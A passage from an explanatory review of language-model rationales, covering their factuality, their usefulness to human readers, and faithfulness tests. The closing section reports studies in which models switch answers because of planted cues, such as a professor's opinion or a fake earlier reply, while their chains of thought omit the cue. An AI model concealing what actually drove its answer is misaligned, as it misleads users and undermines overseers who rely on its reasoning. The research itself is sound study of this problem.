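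With text-davinci-002, the share of factual rationales rose to 83.2% when the model gave the answer first and to 91.6% when it gave the rationale first.

Whether a model writes its answer or its rationale first probably affects which kind of mistake it makes. Once it has answered "Tiffany", it can support that answer only with a false statement. If it writes the rationale first, it starts with someone's profession. It might correctly write that Adam is a governor and that Megan supervises him, but those facts don't show who calls a governor.

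Another test supports this explanation. Ye and Durrett reversed the two statements in the sample rationales, so that the action came before the profession. When InstructGPT wrote its rationale before its answer, consistency rose from 64.8% to 97.6% and factuality fell from 72.8% to 53.6%. The large gap between the two measures on SYNTH therefore depends partly on the wording of the prompt.

On AdvHotpot, which uses more natural text, rationales were also more often consistent than factual, but the gap was only 12 or 13 points. Some inconsistent rationales were better than the answers. For example, when asked where Mike DiNunno's basketball team is based, the model answered with the team's name, "Cheshire Phoenix", although its rationale correctly placed the team in Ellesmere Port.

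### Using false rationales to catch wrong answers

A false rationale can be useful as a warning that the answer is wrong. Ye and Durrett's percentages imply the following counts for InstructGPT:

| Dataset and order | Correct answers with a factual rationale | Correct answers with a nonfactual rationale |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, answer first | 120 of 129 | 17 of 121 |
| AdvHotpot, rationale first | 152 of 199 | 3 of 51 |

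An inconsistent rationale also signaled that the answer might be wrong, but it was less common. On AdvHotpot, only 22 of the 250 rationales were inconsistent when the model wrote the rationale before the answer, and three of those accompanied correct answers. REV does not provide this signal because it does not compare rationales with a source text.

SYNTH's rationales follow a fixed pattern, so a program can check them exactly against the text. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in order, rejected any with a nonfactual rationale, and kept the first that passed. In the puzzle above, this check would reject "Tiffany" because the text does not say that Nicholas is a governor. Because the check is exact, the procedure works well, raising accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8% without changing the model.

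For ordinary text, the researchers estimated factuality from the words that the rationale and the source share. On e-SNLI, the score v is the fraction of the rationale's words that also appear in the premise:

v = words shared with the premise / words in the rationale

For AdvHotpot, each sentence of the rationale was compared with every paragraph and given its highest score. The whole rationale was then given the lowest of its sentences' scores, because one false sentence makes the whole rationale false.

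This is a rough measure. One rationale includes the sentence "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer", but according to the text she is Ukrainian. Four of the five words match, so the sentence scores 0.8. The rationale's other sentence is true, but it scores only about 0.86 because it contains the word "done", which is not in the paragraph. The serious mistake therefore lowers the score only slightly more than a harmless difference in wording.

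A calibrator then combines the score with the model's own confidence:

adjusted probabilities = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the list of probabilities that InstructGPT gave to the three possible labels, and [p; v] is that list with the rationale's score appended. The calibrator learns the weights W and the constants b from labeled examples, and softmax converts the results into new probabilities. The most probable label can change, so the calibrator can correct wrong answers.

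The calibrator needs few examples. The prompt contains 32 examples with explanations, and any further training examples need only labels. The table shows accuracy on e-SNLI with 32 and 128 labeled examples in total.

| Method | 32 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 40.1 | 54.9 |
| InstructGPT without explanations, calibrated on p alone | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| InstructGPT with explanations, calibrated on p alone | 64.4 | 65.4 |
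| InstructGPT with explanations, calibrated on p and v | 64.2 | 68.5 |

Without calibration, InstructGPT with explanations scored 59.4%. Calibration raised this to 68.5%, but about two-thirds of the gain came from adjusting the probabilities alone. The rationale's score added 3.1 points with 128 labels and nothing with 32. The researchers acknowledge that e-SNLI explanations do not really involve factuality, so the score must reflect some other sign of a good answer on that dataset.

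RoBERTa is a much smaller language model that the researchers fine-tuned to choose a label. It writes no explanation, so the comparison measures only accuracy, not whether fine-tuned rationales are better or worse than prompted ones. The comparison also tests fine-tuning where it is weakest, with very little data. On SYNTH, RoBERTa could not exceed 50% accuracy with 16 examples but came close to 100% with roughly 500.

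On AdvHotpot, the researchers used the calibrator to help decide which questions to answer. They ranked answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy over every possible cutoff. This score was 59.6 without explanations, 64.4 with them, and 68.8 after calibration with 64 labeled examples.

*TrAC* (2026) describes a related method that checks consistency instead of factuality. It removes the model's answer, adds "The final answer is" to the reasoning, and has the model answer again. In an illustrative example, the reasoning reaches x − 2 = 8 but the model answers 8. The second answer is 10, and the mismatch lowers the estimated probability that the original answer is correct. This check would probably miss a mistake like "Nicholas is a governor", because the false statement leads to the same wrong answer both times.

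### How often are fine-tuned rationales wrong?

Studies of fine-tuned models rarely check rationales against a text the way Ye and Durrett did. Most evaluate whether the explanation is correct or justifies the answer, criteria that only partly cover factuality.

The training explanations also contain errors. According to *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, 9.62% of the human explanations in e-SNLI are wrong. For entailment explanations, the error rate is 19.55%.

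Early models trained on e-SNLI did much worse, as described earlier. Camburu and colleagues also tested the answer-first model on two other inference datasets without further training. When the model's label was correct, its explanation was correct 30.64% of the time on one dataset and only 1.92% on the other, where most explanations were nonsense or off topic. Even the wrong explanations on the first dataset were generally valid statements, so a rationale can be true without being a correct explanation.

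A trained model can also contradict itself. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019) rewrote a model's e-SNLI explanations to say the opposite, then searched for inputs that made the model produce the rewritten versions. Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations. Because the search was deliberate, this is not the rate at which contradictions occur in normal use.

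Later models did better. In *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021), Majumder, Camburu and colleagues had people judge whether explanations justified correct answers, using FEB's four-point scale from "yes" to "no" on 250 explanations per model and dataset. The table shows the percentage of "no" answers for human explanations, a fine-tuned T5, and the researchers' own fine-tuned system, which looks up relevant everyday knowledge before writing an explanation.

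| Dataset | Human explanations | Fine-tuned T5 | System with added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 2.7 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| ComVE | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.8 |
| CoS-E | 1.8 | 10.5 | 2.1 |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Here, people gave a plain "no" to only 1.8% of the human explanations in CoS-E, but in Narang and colleagues' study they rejected 84%.

Two studies compare prompted and fine-tuned models on something close to factuality, with conflicting results. Joshi and colleagues had five people judge whether each rationale for a StrategyQA question was factually valid. GPT-3's rationales generally did better than those of the two fine-tuned T5 models. But GPT-3 was also far larger, and the raters agreed poorly on the factual validity of its rationales (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

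The other study, *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023), asked models to explain how a situation could lead to a given outcome, often an unlikely one. In one example, Cameron dislikes sushi but stays to eat more, perhaps to avoid disappointing a partner. These explanations have to invent details, but they should not contradict the situation. People judged 100 explanations per model and dataset, and the table shows the percentage without a contradiction.

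| Model | Method | Unlikely story endings | Unlikely social outcomes | Ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Prompted | 76 | 93 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 94 | 98 | 99 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Fine-tuned | 89 | 93 | 99 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | Fine-tuned | 80 | 94 | 95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuned | 88 | 96 | 96 |

On unlikely story endings, all three fine-tuned models contradicted the situation less often than GPT-3, despite being far smaller. GPT-4 did best, but the fine-tuned models had learned from explanations that GPT-4 wrote. On the other two datasets, the differences are mostly too small to interpret with 100 items each.

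No study appears to have prompted one copy of a model, fine-tuned another on human rationales, and checked both copies' rationales against the same texts. The closest is the medical experiment in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, where fine-tuning made the reasoning more factual. But the researchers fine-tuned the model on other models' reasoning and checked its facts against textbooks instead of a supplied passage.

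### Unsupported steps and contradictions in current models

In English, current models rarely give an answer that their reasoning does not support. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) prompted six Llama and Qwen models to think step by step about multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and government. They removed the final answer from about 66,000 responses and had another model, Llama 4 Scout, choose the option that the reasoning supported, or "inconclusive". The table shows how often its choice differed from the original answer, as a range across the six models.

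| Responses | English (%) | Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.9–3.1 | 8.5–13.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 3.4–12.9 | 18.0–28.1 |

As with InstructGPT, a mismatch is a warning sign, but most wrong answers don't have one. Qwen3-32B in its longer "thinking" mode had the lowest mismatch rate in English, at 0.9%, compared with 2.2% without that mode. Of the errors the evaluator detected, 24% were ambiguous facts, 23% unsupported claims and 18% illogical leaps.

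These rates are uncertain because the evaluator matched the human consensus on only 62.5% of 24 test cases. It was also given the question, so it may sometimes have chosen the correct answer from its own knowledge. That would hide some mismatches when the model was right and create false ones when it was wrong. The Korean responses were machine-translated first, which could have added errors.

Mismatches can be much more common on hard tasks. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that in 434 of 697 incorrect responses (62%) on a counting task, the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some responses described the task without doing any arithmetic, and others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting. Some companies show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so missing steps may have been in the full version.

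Correct reasoning can also end in a wrong answer. *EngTrace* (2025) tested models on engineering problems with known intermediate results. For the four lowest-scoring models, up to 25% of wrong answers came after reasoning that had reached all of these results.

Flawed steps are more common than outright mismatches. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used several models to look for flaws in the reasoning of nemotron-3-super, which solved 80% of the problems from a 2026 mathematics competition.

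| Final answer | Defects per response | Fatal defects per response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Wrong | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Rationales for correct answers had about one defect on average. Rationales for wrong answers had about 14 times as many fatal defects, which agrees with Ye and Durrett's finding that bad rationales tend to accompany bad answers. Harder problems may also need longer reasoning, which leaves more room for mistakes.

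*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each conclusion relied on in the written argument and found that most erroneous steps did not feed into the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and models without reasoning training were exceptions on competition mathematics, where more of their errors did. On multiple-choice science questions, those models could more easily reach the correct option despite an error. These findings describe the written argument, and it is a separate question of faithfulness whether the model actually used the steps its text appears to rely on.

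Training a model to reason at length does not necessarily make it more factual. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models on three benchmarks and found significantly more false statements after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, however, reinforcement learning made medical reasoning more factual. The effect may depend on whether the training covers the subject being tested.

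## Do the rationales help a person reach the right answer?

A rationale can be convincing, informative or even true without helping anyone get the answer right. In a 2023 test, GPT-3's prompted rationales helped people slightly more often than rationales from two fine-tuned T5 models did. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3's rationales also left people with a wrong answer much less often. Recent user studies no longer compare the two methods. Most find that explanations from newer models make people accept correct answers more often, but only some find that explanations help people reject wrong ones.

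### Answering before and after

Joshi and colleagues used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. They avoided natural language inference and CommonsenseQA because people already did better than models on those tasks, so a rationale would have had little to teach them. For each question:

1. Five crowdworkers answered on their own.
2. They read a model's rationale without seeing the model's answer.
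3. They answered again.

The majority answer at each stage put the rationale in one of three groups:

- **Useful:** people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards.
- **Not useful:** people were wrong afterwards, whatever they had answered before.
- **Unsure:** people were right both times.

One rationale that was not useful was for a question about whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. It described Atkins as a good friend who had recorded with 50 Cent, but Atkins is Ja Rule, with whom 50 Cent had a long feud. Another rationale, labeled "unsure", said that a sea turtle cannot play tennis, partly because sea turtles "cannot swim well under water", but people didn't need the rationale to answer that question.

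The table gives percentages of questions. The rows for people's final accuracy add up "useful" and "unsure".

| | T5-Large, all training data | T5-3B, 128 examples | GPT-3, six examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **StrategyQA** | | | |
| Useful | 15.1 | 18.1 | 20.3 |
| Not useful | 44.1 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| Unsure | 40.8 | 46.7 | 53.9 |
| People's final accuracy | 55.9 | 64.8 | 74.2 |
| Model's own accuracy | 67.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
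| **OpenBookQA** | | | |
| Useful | 14.9 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| Not useful | 59.8 | 50.6 | 54.2 |
| Unsure | 25.3 | 34.5 | 29.7 |
| People's final accuracy | 40.2 | 49.4 | 45.8 |

On StrategyQA, T5-Large was the most accurate model but also had the most unhelpful rationales. People would have scored 11 points higher by copying its answers than they did by reading its rationales. In contrast, people who read GPT-3's rationales scored 14 points higher than GPT-3 itself. A likely reason is that T5-Large learned from the training data which answer to expect without learning the facts behind it. Its rationales were less factual than GPT-3's, and raters found more irrelevant and redundant sentences in them.

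GPT-3's advantage over T5-Large is clearer for unhelpful rationales than for useful ones. With 458 questions, its 5-point lead in useful rationales is about two standard errors, while the 18-point gap in unhelpful ones is about six. Model size could explain much of this, as in the earlier comparisons. T5-3B also did better than T5-Large despite training on far fewer examples.

The differences were smaller on OpenBookQA, where T5-3B had the fewest unhelpful rationales. After reading any model's rationales, people were less accurate than the model that wrote them.

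### What the three groups hide

"Not useful" covers both people whom the rationale misled and people who were wrong before and after reading it. The results allow a rough estimate of how often people were misled. All three models explained the same StrategyQA questions, so people probably had about the same accuracy before reading each model's rationales. If so, that accuracy was at least 53.9%, the share of questions that people got right both before and after reading GPT-3's rationales. With T5-Large, that share was only 40.8%, so its rationales must have changed a right answer to a wrong one on at least 13% of questions. They changed a wrong answer to a right one on 15%, so reading them raised accuracy by at most two points.

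"Useful" would also include rationales that only made people doubt themselves, because anyone who abandons a wrong answer to a yes/no question switches to the right one. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without a rationale, which would have shown how often people change their minds anyway. "Unsure" can also include rationales that helped, for instance by confirming a lucky guess.

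Reporting all four outcomes avoids the first problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with cited sources, and answered again. Of 736 decisions, 498 stayed right, 110 went from wrong to right, 105 stayed wrong and 23 went from right to wrong. By the earlier definitions, 15% of the AI system's answers were useful and 17% were not, but fewer than one in five of those that were not useful misled the physician. The physicians saw an answer with sources instead of a rationale alone, so the proportions may differ for rationales.

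### Predicting which rationales help

Human studies are expensive, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to predict whether a rationale will help. They first tested whether the correctness of the model's answer predicts this. They measured the association with Theil's U, the share of the uncertainty about one variable that knowing the other removes. Theil's U was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA, which they describe as close to no association.

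For individual models on StrategyQA, U ranged from 0.005 for T5-Large to 0.111 for GPT-3. U makes associations look weaker than they are, since two evenly split yes/no variables that matched 69% of the time would have a U of only about 0.11. A correct answer from GPT-3 may therefore be a modest clue that its rationale helps, while one from T5-Large is almost no clue.

BERTScore, which measures similarity to the human explanation, did no better. Its correlation ratio with human utility was 0.041 on StrategyQA and 0.055 on OpenBookQA. A ratio of 0 means the three groups have the same average score.

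The researchers then had people check StrategyQA rationales for eight properties, including grammar, factual validity, conciseness, new information and whether the text gives away the answer. A statistical model estimated how each property affected a reader's chance of answering correctly. No single property made much difference. The most helpful pair was good grammar and giving away the answer, but its estimated effect was smaller than the margin of error. The estimated chance of a correct answer was 33% for a rationale with none of the properties and 53% for one with all except coherence (freedom from irrelevant inventions) and support for the model's own answer. The researchers infer that people can ignore inventions unrelated to the question, but the wide margins of error make this conclusion tentative.

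A better predictor came from asking whether people could use a rationale on a new question. GPT-3 wrote three kinds of variation on each StrategyQA question, and people checked them:

- A rephrased question keeps the answer. "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes whether his name was derived from his father.
- A counterfactual question reverses it. Whether the Moscow Kremlin could fit inside Disneyland becomes whether the Kremlin is bigger.
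- A similar-reasoning question uses some of the same steps. Whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be bad for health becomes whether oranges can.

Crowdworkers answered these questions with the rationale for the original question. The table shows their accuracy for the three models combined, grouped by the rationale's result on the original question.

| New question | Useful (%) | Not useful (%) | Unsure (%) |
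|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 72.3 | 24.3 | 90.5 |
| Counterfactual | 68.2 | 39.3 | 55.0 |
| Similar reasoning | 45.7 | 38.5 | 71.8 |

The large gap on rephrased questions is almost guaranteed, because the answer is the same and the groups depend on whether people got the original question right. The counterfactual questions are a stronger test, because people who merely repeated the original answer would get them wrong. The 68.2% accuracy with useful rationales therefore suggests that people learned something from them. On similar-reasoning questions, accuracy was only 7 points higher with useful rationales than with unhelpful ones.

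### GEN-U

GEN-U automates this test by replacing the people with two fine-tuned T5-Base models. One sees only the new question, and the other also sees the rationale for the original. Each new question gets a score:

- −1 if the model with the rationale answers incorrectly
- 0 if both models answer correctly
- 1 if only the model with the rationale answers correctly

A rationale's GEN-U score is the most common of these values. The score's association with human utility (U = 0.227) was much stronger than that of task accuracy (U = 0.035), but the researchers still consider it low.

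They then used GEN-U to train T5-Large further with an algorithm called Quark. The model writes rationales, Quark labels each one with its GEN-U score, and the model learns to write text that matches a given label. At test time it receives the label for the best score.

| StrategyQA | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 15.1 | 17.0 |
| Not useful | 44.1 | 40.2 |
| Unsure | 40.8 | 42.8 |
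| Model's accuracy | 67.0 | 65.1 |

After the training, the share of useful rationales rose by 2 percentage points and the share that the researchers call misleading fell by 4, although the misleading group includes cases where people were already wrong before they saw the rationale. These changes amount to 9 and 18 of the 458 questions and could easily be due to chance. The model also answered about nine fewer questions correctly, and its rationales were still much worse than GPT-3's.

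*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses weaker models as readers, giving them longer and longer portions of a strong model's reasoning and recording how their accuracy changes. Human readers vary more than this test accounts for, since an explanation that suits a beginner may tell an expert nothing. In the user studies of *ELI-Why* (2025), GPT-4's explanations often didn't match the reader's level of education and were especially uninformative for advanced learners.

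### Do explanations from newer models improve decisions?

Most recent studies show people the AI's answer as well as its explanation, as real products do, so the fair comparison is with people who see the answer alone. Researchers also choose questions so that the AI is often wrong, because an explanation should ideally help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from GPT-4o. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people with a high-school education to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. In both studies, half of the answers were right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen,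 Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5. Of those answers, 60% were right.

The table shows how often people decided correctly with the answer alone and with an explanation added.

| Study | Explanation | AI right (%) | AI wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Written for the answer | 67.2 → 78.2 | 21.8 → 17.2 |
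| Palod and colleagues | R1's original reasoning | 60.4 → 75.0 | 45.8 → 46.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 60.4 → 74.0 | 45.8 → 42.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60.4 → 67.7 | 45.8 → 53.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Written for the answer | 62.5 → 89.2 | 27.5 → 47.5 |

Explanations helped people accept right answers in every case. The effect on wrong answers ranged from a small loss to a 20-point gain.

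Palod and colleagues conclude that original reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments for both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper's figures support this less clearly than it suggests. R1's reasoning made people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4% in both conditions. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so the 7-point improvement in rejecting wrong answers is about one standard error.

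In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held at other AI accuracy levels, explanations would improve decisions overall whenever the AI was right more than about 30% of the time. Most current systems would easily exceed that rate, but people would still catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, links to sources without an explanation raised people's accuracy from 21.8% to 31.8%.

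The LSAT result is the most favorable. ChatGPT-5's explanations raised people's overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%, while explanations written by experts raised it to only 55.5%. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, whereas someone who doesn't know a fact can't check it from the explanation. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes, and the study used only ten questions and 20 people per condition.

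In other tasks, adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not improve people's accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict students' grades or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and had no significant effect on accuracy.

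The effect of a better explanation can also be hard to separate from the effect of a better answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's chain of thought scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of cases correctly when it wrote a chain of thought and 75% when it didn't. On cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect. The researchers credit the chain of thought with helping radiologists spot errors, yet radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with it (30.4%) as without it (25.0% to 30.6%).

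### What readers overlook

Visible contradictions help people catch wrong answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 30.3% of the time if the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

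Gaps in the reasoning are harder to see. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in chains of thought about moral situations and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained a mistake. People reported a mistake in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail and 39.4% with a missing step, compared with 15.5% of sound chains. Confident wording made them less likely to report an error. The participants knew to look for mistakes, so ordinary readers may notice fewer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds that even accurate reasoning can be laid out so that an error is hard to find.

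Sources can also reassure people wrongly. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a physician started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because the AI's answer had already convinced them.

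Explanations may also lead people to neglect what they alone know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment in which 752 people made hiring decisions with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Halfway through, they were given each candidate's personality score, which they knew the AI did not have. This raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, but by 15.0 to 16.2 points among those who also saw its reasoning. The reasoning had modestly improved decisions in the first half, so part of the difference may come from a higher starting point. But even with the personality scores, people who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI about 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw only the recommendation.

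## Do rationales show what produced the answer?

Several existing tests can show that a rationale doesn't reflect what produced the answer, but none can prove that it does. Fine-tuned T5 models passed two basic checks for a link between answer and rationale, but models of the same type failed a stricter test in 2023. When a planted cue changes a prompted model's answer, the rationale often leaves the cue out. Models trained to reason mention such cues more often, but not reliably. On ordinary cases, explanations from recent models help an observer predict how the model will answer similar cases.

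### Why the tests are indirect

A rationale can sound convincing and still omit what decided the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes a model that was asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. It correctly chose the Mississippian culture. When the researchers added that a Stanford professor favored Hohokam, the model switched to Hohokam in one response and wrote that "Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders", without mentioning the professor. A reader who saw only this rationale would take the wrong answer for an ordinary factual mistake.

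To test whether a rationale is faithful, researchers work out something that should be true if it is, then check whether that holds. They can't compare the rationale directly with the model's real reasoning, because that reasoning consists of a huge number of arithmetic operations that nobody can fully translate into reasons. Failing the test counts against the rationale, but a rationale can pass for reasons other than being faithful.

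Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests therefore measure only self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. An answer and a rationale that agree could still come from separate internal processes, as Wiegreffe and colleagues warned, and a model could contradict itself even if the same process produced both.

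### Two checks that fine-tuned models passed

In the study that introduced RQ, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5-Base models they had fine-tuned on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E. The models wrote the answer before the rationale.

In one check, the researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the input, as Chen and colleagues later did with REV. If the answer and the rationale are closely linked, they should break down at about the same noise level. The researchers counted how many answers changed and measured the quality of the rationales with RQ.

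Accuracy and RQ deteriorated together. On the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between σ² = 15 and 20, and RQ reached its lowest point at 20. One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. Up to σ² = 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a suitable reason, such as "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20, it no longer gave any of the answer choices, and its rationale was "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other datasets gave similar results.

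This is weak evidence, because that much noise stops the model from writing sensible text at all. Even two unrelated pieces of text from the same model might break down at the same noise level.

For the other check, the researchers tested whether the same input words matter for both outputs:

1. For each input token, they calculated how strongly a tiny change to its vector x would change the scores l that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. The importance of the token for the answer is Σₖ ‖∂lₖ/∂x‖₁, summed over the answer's tokens k. They calculated its importance for the rationale in the same way, using the rationale's tokens.
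2. They hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that mattered most for one output and trained a new model on the incomplete inputs.
3. They measured how much the other output suffered, compared with hiding the same share of tokens at random.

Hiding the words that mattered most for the rationale lowered the accuracy of T5's answers more than hiding random words did, though less than hiding the words that mattered most for the answer. Hiding the words that mattered most for the answer also damaged the rationales more than hiding random words did, so T5 passed the test in both directions on all three datasets.

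A faithful model should pass these checks, because an answer and a rationale that depend on different words are unlikely to have the same basis. But an unfaithful model can also pass, because it can use the same words differently for the answer and the rationale. It might choose "have fun" because "friends" and "fun" often appear together, and then write about good times because the annotators did. Because T5 writes its answer first, it can also produce a rationale that fits the answer, whatever led to it. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe the two properties as necessary but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the thresholds for passing were loose.

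An alternative is to design the system so that the answer depends on the rationale. In Camburu and colleagues' explain-first models, a separate network answers from the rationale alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this works poorly for everyday questions, because a rationale usually makes sense only alongside its question. On the second version of CoS-E, a model that saw only the human rationale answered 68.6% of questions correctly, compared with 80.8% for a model that also saw the question. With machine-written rationales alone, accuracy was 45.5% if the model that wrote them was trained only to write rationales, and 53.2% if it was also trained to answer questions.

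### A stricter test of T5

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-Base on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, but got a much less favorable result. They inserted words into each input until the model changed its answer, then checked whether the new explanation mentioned any of those words. In one e-SNLI item, they changed the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit", and the model's label changed from neutral to contradiction. Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which didn't mention the color.

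The team tried four designs, which differed in whether one model or two produced the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation depended on a particular answer. The table gives the range across them.

| Dataset | Test items where an insertion changed the answer (%) | Of those, items where the explanation left out the insertion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67 | 49–58 |
| CoS-E | 57–67 | 82–88 |
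| ComVE | 58–63 | 74–84 |

No design was consistently more faithful than the others. The team tried many insertions per item, some from a model trained for the purpose and some at random, so these figures are not failure rates for normal use. An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely more on other words. The team thinks this is rare but did not test it.

The team also turned explanations into new inputs. One model had labeled a pair of sentences neutral because "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The team then gave it "People are talking" as a premise and "They are having a chat" as a hypothesis, and the model answered that the first entails the second, contradicting its explanation. The team found such conflicts in 23% to 40% of all ComVE items, depending on the design, and in 8% to 10% of e-SNLI items, but it could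 build a new input for fewer than half of the e-SNLI items.

### Planted cues in prompted models

The best-known test for prompted models adds a misleading cue to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Parcalabescu and Frank, the cues included a suggested answer, or sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". Models of that time could follow such a cue without mentioning it in their chains of thought.

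Chua and Evans applied the test to reasoning models, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They recorded a model's answer without a cue, added a cue pointing to a different choice, and kept only the cases where the model switched to that choice. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought described the cue's effect on the answer rather than merely repeating the cue.

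The table shows how often models acknowledged the cue when they switched. The last column gives the best result for each cue among seven models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Qwen reasoning model (%) | Gemini reasoning model (%) | Best model without reasoning training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59 | 47 | 68 | 13 |
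| A black square beside one choice, as in the sample questions | 25 | 17 | 35 | 3 |
| A long argument for one choice | 34 | 16 | 47 | 2 |
| An answer presented as the model's own earlier reply | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The user asking "Are you sure?" | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training, acknowledged the professor's opinion only 7% of the time. Reasoning training seems to help, but even the reasoning models failed to mention most cues in most cases. A small part of the failures may be due to chance, since models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time without any cue, while the reasoning models typically switched 10% to 30% of the time with one.

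Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary chat training discourages such admissions. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores whole responses for qualities that people like. As indirect evidence, Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of the developers' actual reward models. It gave the higher score to the response that did not acknowledge the cue in 63% to 71% of pairs, excluding ties. DeepSeek mainly rewarded R1 for correct final answers, which does not discourage acknowledging a cue in the same way.

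Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of cue in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and reported a lower rate for R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and R1 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of cue, worded more explicitly. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They had little to do with model size, as two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

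The rates depend heavily on how the answers are graded. Young graded the same 10,276 switched answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. In the other, a keyword search accepted any matching phrase, and a panel of three models judged the answers without a match.

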